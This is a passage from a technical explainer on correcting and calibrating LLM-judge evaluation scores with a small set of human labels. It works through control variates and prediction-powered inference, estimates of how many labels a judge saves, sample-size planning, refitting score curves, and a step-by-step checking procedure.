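$$\hat\theta=\bar y_n-\alpha\,(\bar s_n-\bar s_N)$$

Here ȳ_n is the average human label, s̄_n is the judge's average on the labelled cases, and s̄_N is its average on all cases. The bracket measures whether the judge scored the labelled sample higher or lower than the full set. In the example, the judge passed 78% of the labelled answers and 80% of all answers, so the sample scored slightly low by chance and the human average of 65% should go up a little.

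Basic prediction-powered inference uses α = 1, which gives 0.65 + 0.02 = 0.67. The method of *control variates*, which comes from computer simulation, chooses the α that makes the estimate most precise:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{Cov}(y,s)}{\text{Var}(s)}$$

This is the slope of a straight line fitted to predict human labels from judge scores. In the example, the covariance is 0.60 − 0.65 × 0.78 = 0.093 and the variance is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.172, so α is 0.54 and the estimate is 0.661. Any fixed α gives an unbiased estimate because the bracketed term is zero on average. Calculating α from the same labels adds a small bias. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) found this bias negligible.

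Landesberg and Narayan's preferred estimate has the same form, but with mapped scores instead of raw ones and α = 1. Here it gives 0.625 + 0.0375 ≈ 0.66.

### How many labels does a judge save?

If N is large, the variance of the control-variates estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where σ² is the variance of the human labels and ρ is the correlation between human labels and judge scores. The judge therefore saves a share ρ² of the labels. In the example ρ² is 0.22, so 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts are worth about as much as 128 human labels alone. The margin of error shrinks from 9.3 points to 8.3, or only to 9.1 with α = 1. That is a poor return for a judge that agrees with people on 77% of answers.

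Real judges have done no better on human preferences. On pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 saved 12.2% of the labels on average and a much smaller model saved 8.3%. The smaller model's saving rose to 24.8% after they trained it on human votes about other models. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68.34% of comparisons. If both options win equally often and the errors are symmetric, that implies a correlation of 0.37 and a saving of about 13%. The savings are small partly because a single human vote is noisy, which limits how well any judge can predict it.

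von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, had a similar experience with a system that looks up documents before answering. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, passed 88% of the right answers but also 43% of the wrong ones. Adding 5,000 of its verdicts to 200 human labels narrowed the interval for the share of right answers from 12.5 points to 11.5. The formula predicts about that much, since these error rates imply a ρ² between 0.13 and 0.17.

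Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for right-or-wrong scores, if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions itself, marks a model right when their answers agree, and both are right 80% of the time with independent errors. Then ρ² is only 0.26.

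Uncorrected scores are much worse in this situation. Suppose several new models correctly answer every question that the judge does, plus some that it gets wrong. On yes-or-no questions, the judge marks each of those extra right answers as wrong, so it ranks the models in exactly the reverse order. A weak judge is therefore still worth correcting, even when the correction saves few labels.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the variance formula into a way to plan a study. Suppose n* human labels would give the precision one wants without a judge. With judge scores on N cases, the number of human labels needed is

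$$n=\frac{n^*N(1-\rho^2)}{N-n^*\rho^2}$$

The table applies this to a study that would otherwise need 200 human labels:

| ρ² | 400 judge scores | 2,000 judge scores | Unlimited judge scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena) | 188 | 179 | 176 |
| 0.25 | 172 | 154 | 150 |
| 0.50 (limit for a judge no better than the model) | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.80 | 67 | 44 | 40 |

Adding more judge scores soon stops helping, especially with a weak judge. Researchers have to estimate ρ² from a pilot sample, and overestimating it leads to a study that is too small.

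If the judge is better on some kinds of case than others, labelling more of the cases where it is weak gives the same precision with fewer labels. In Kim's example, ρ² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 cases and 0.3 for the other half. The best plan takes 33 labels from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in all, while labelling both halves at the same rate takes about 101. The saving is modest, at most 12.9% in the settings Kim tried. A bad split, with 150 labels from the first half and 45 from the second, needs 195 labels for the same precision.

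### Refitting the curve

Correcting the average doesn't change any individual score, so someone who uses the scores one at a time, for example to decide which answers need human review, has to refit the curve.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 ways to refit the scores of four judges, including GPT-5, on five collections of human ratings. Fourteen of the 17 were significantly better than the raw scores. The labels and test cases came from the same collection, so this is evidence for refitting in the target domain but not for moving a curve from another domain. The typical rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after refitting, because refitting corrects a judge's scale but doesn't make it better at telling good answers from bad ones.

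Quantile matching came first overall in their comparison, but it isn't a good choice for calibration. It gives the judge's scores the same spread as the human ratings, for example by mapping the judge's 90th percentile to the human 90th percentile. If the ratings are bell-shaped and the correlation is 0.5, answers that the judge scores one standard deviation above average get human ratings only half a standard deviation above average, so the mapped scores are too extreme. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling avoid this because they predict each human label from the judge's score for the same answer.

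### Checking, refitting, correcting or refusing

The sample sizes in this procedure are rough, and assume outcomes of 0 or 1.

1. **Draw the labels at random from the target domain.** If some kinds of case are more likely to be chosen, record each case's chance of selection and weight it accordingly. Complaints or other cases that people happened to look at won't do.
2. **If only an average or a ranking of systems matters, correct the average.** Use control variates for each system, with labels from that system. There is no need to test the old curve first, because the estimate doesn't rely on it.
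3. **If individual scores matter, check the old curve.** Choose a tolerance in advance, such as 5 points, then compute the mean residual with its interval, both overall and in three to five score groups. Keep the curve only if the intervals lie within the tolerance. A margin of 5 points takes about 300 labels for the overall figure, and about as many again for each score group. If there is a decision threshold, collect extra labels near it.
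4. **If the error is clearly larger than the tolerance, refit.** With a few dozen labels, fit one parameter, either a temperature or a shift. Platt scaling needs a hundred or more, and isotonic regression several hundred. Test the new map on labels that it wasn't fitted on, and compare it with the old curve, the raw scores and a constant equal to the target's average outcome. A map that can't beat the constant isn't worth using.
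5. **If the intervals are too wide to decide, collect more labels or report only the corrected average.**
6. **Refuse to report a calibrated score** if there are no labels from the target and no good argument for what stayed the same, or if the labellers themselves aren't reliable enough to serve as the standard.

In the example with 100 labels and a tolerance of 5 points, the mean residual could be anywhere from −5 to +12 points, so the procedure ends at step 5. The company can report that about 66% of the answers are right, give or take 8 points, but it can't yet say that an answer the judge passed has a 75% chance of being right.
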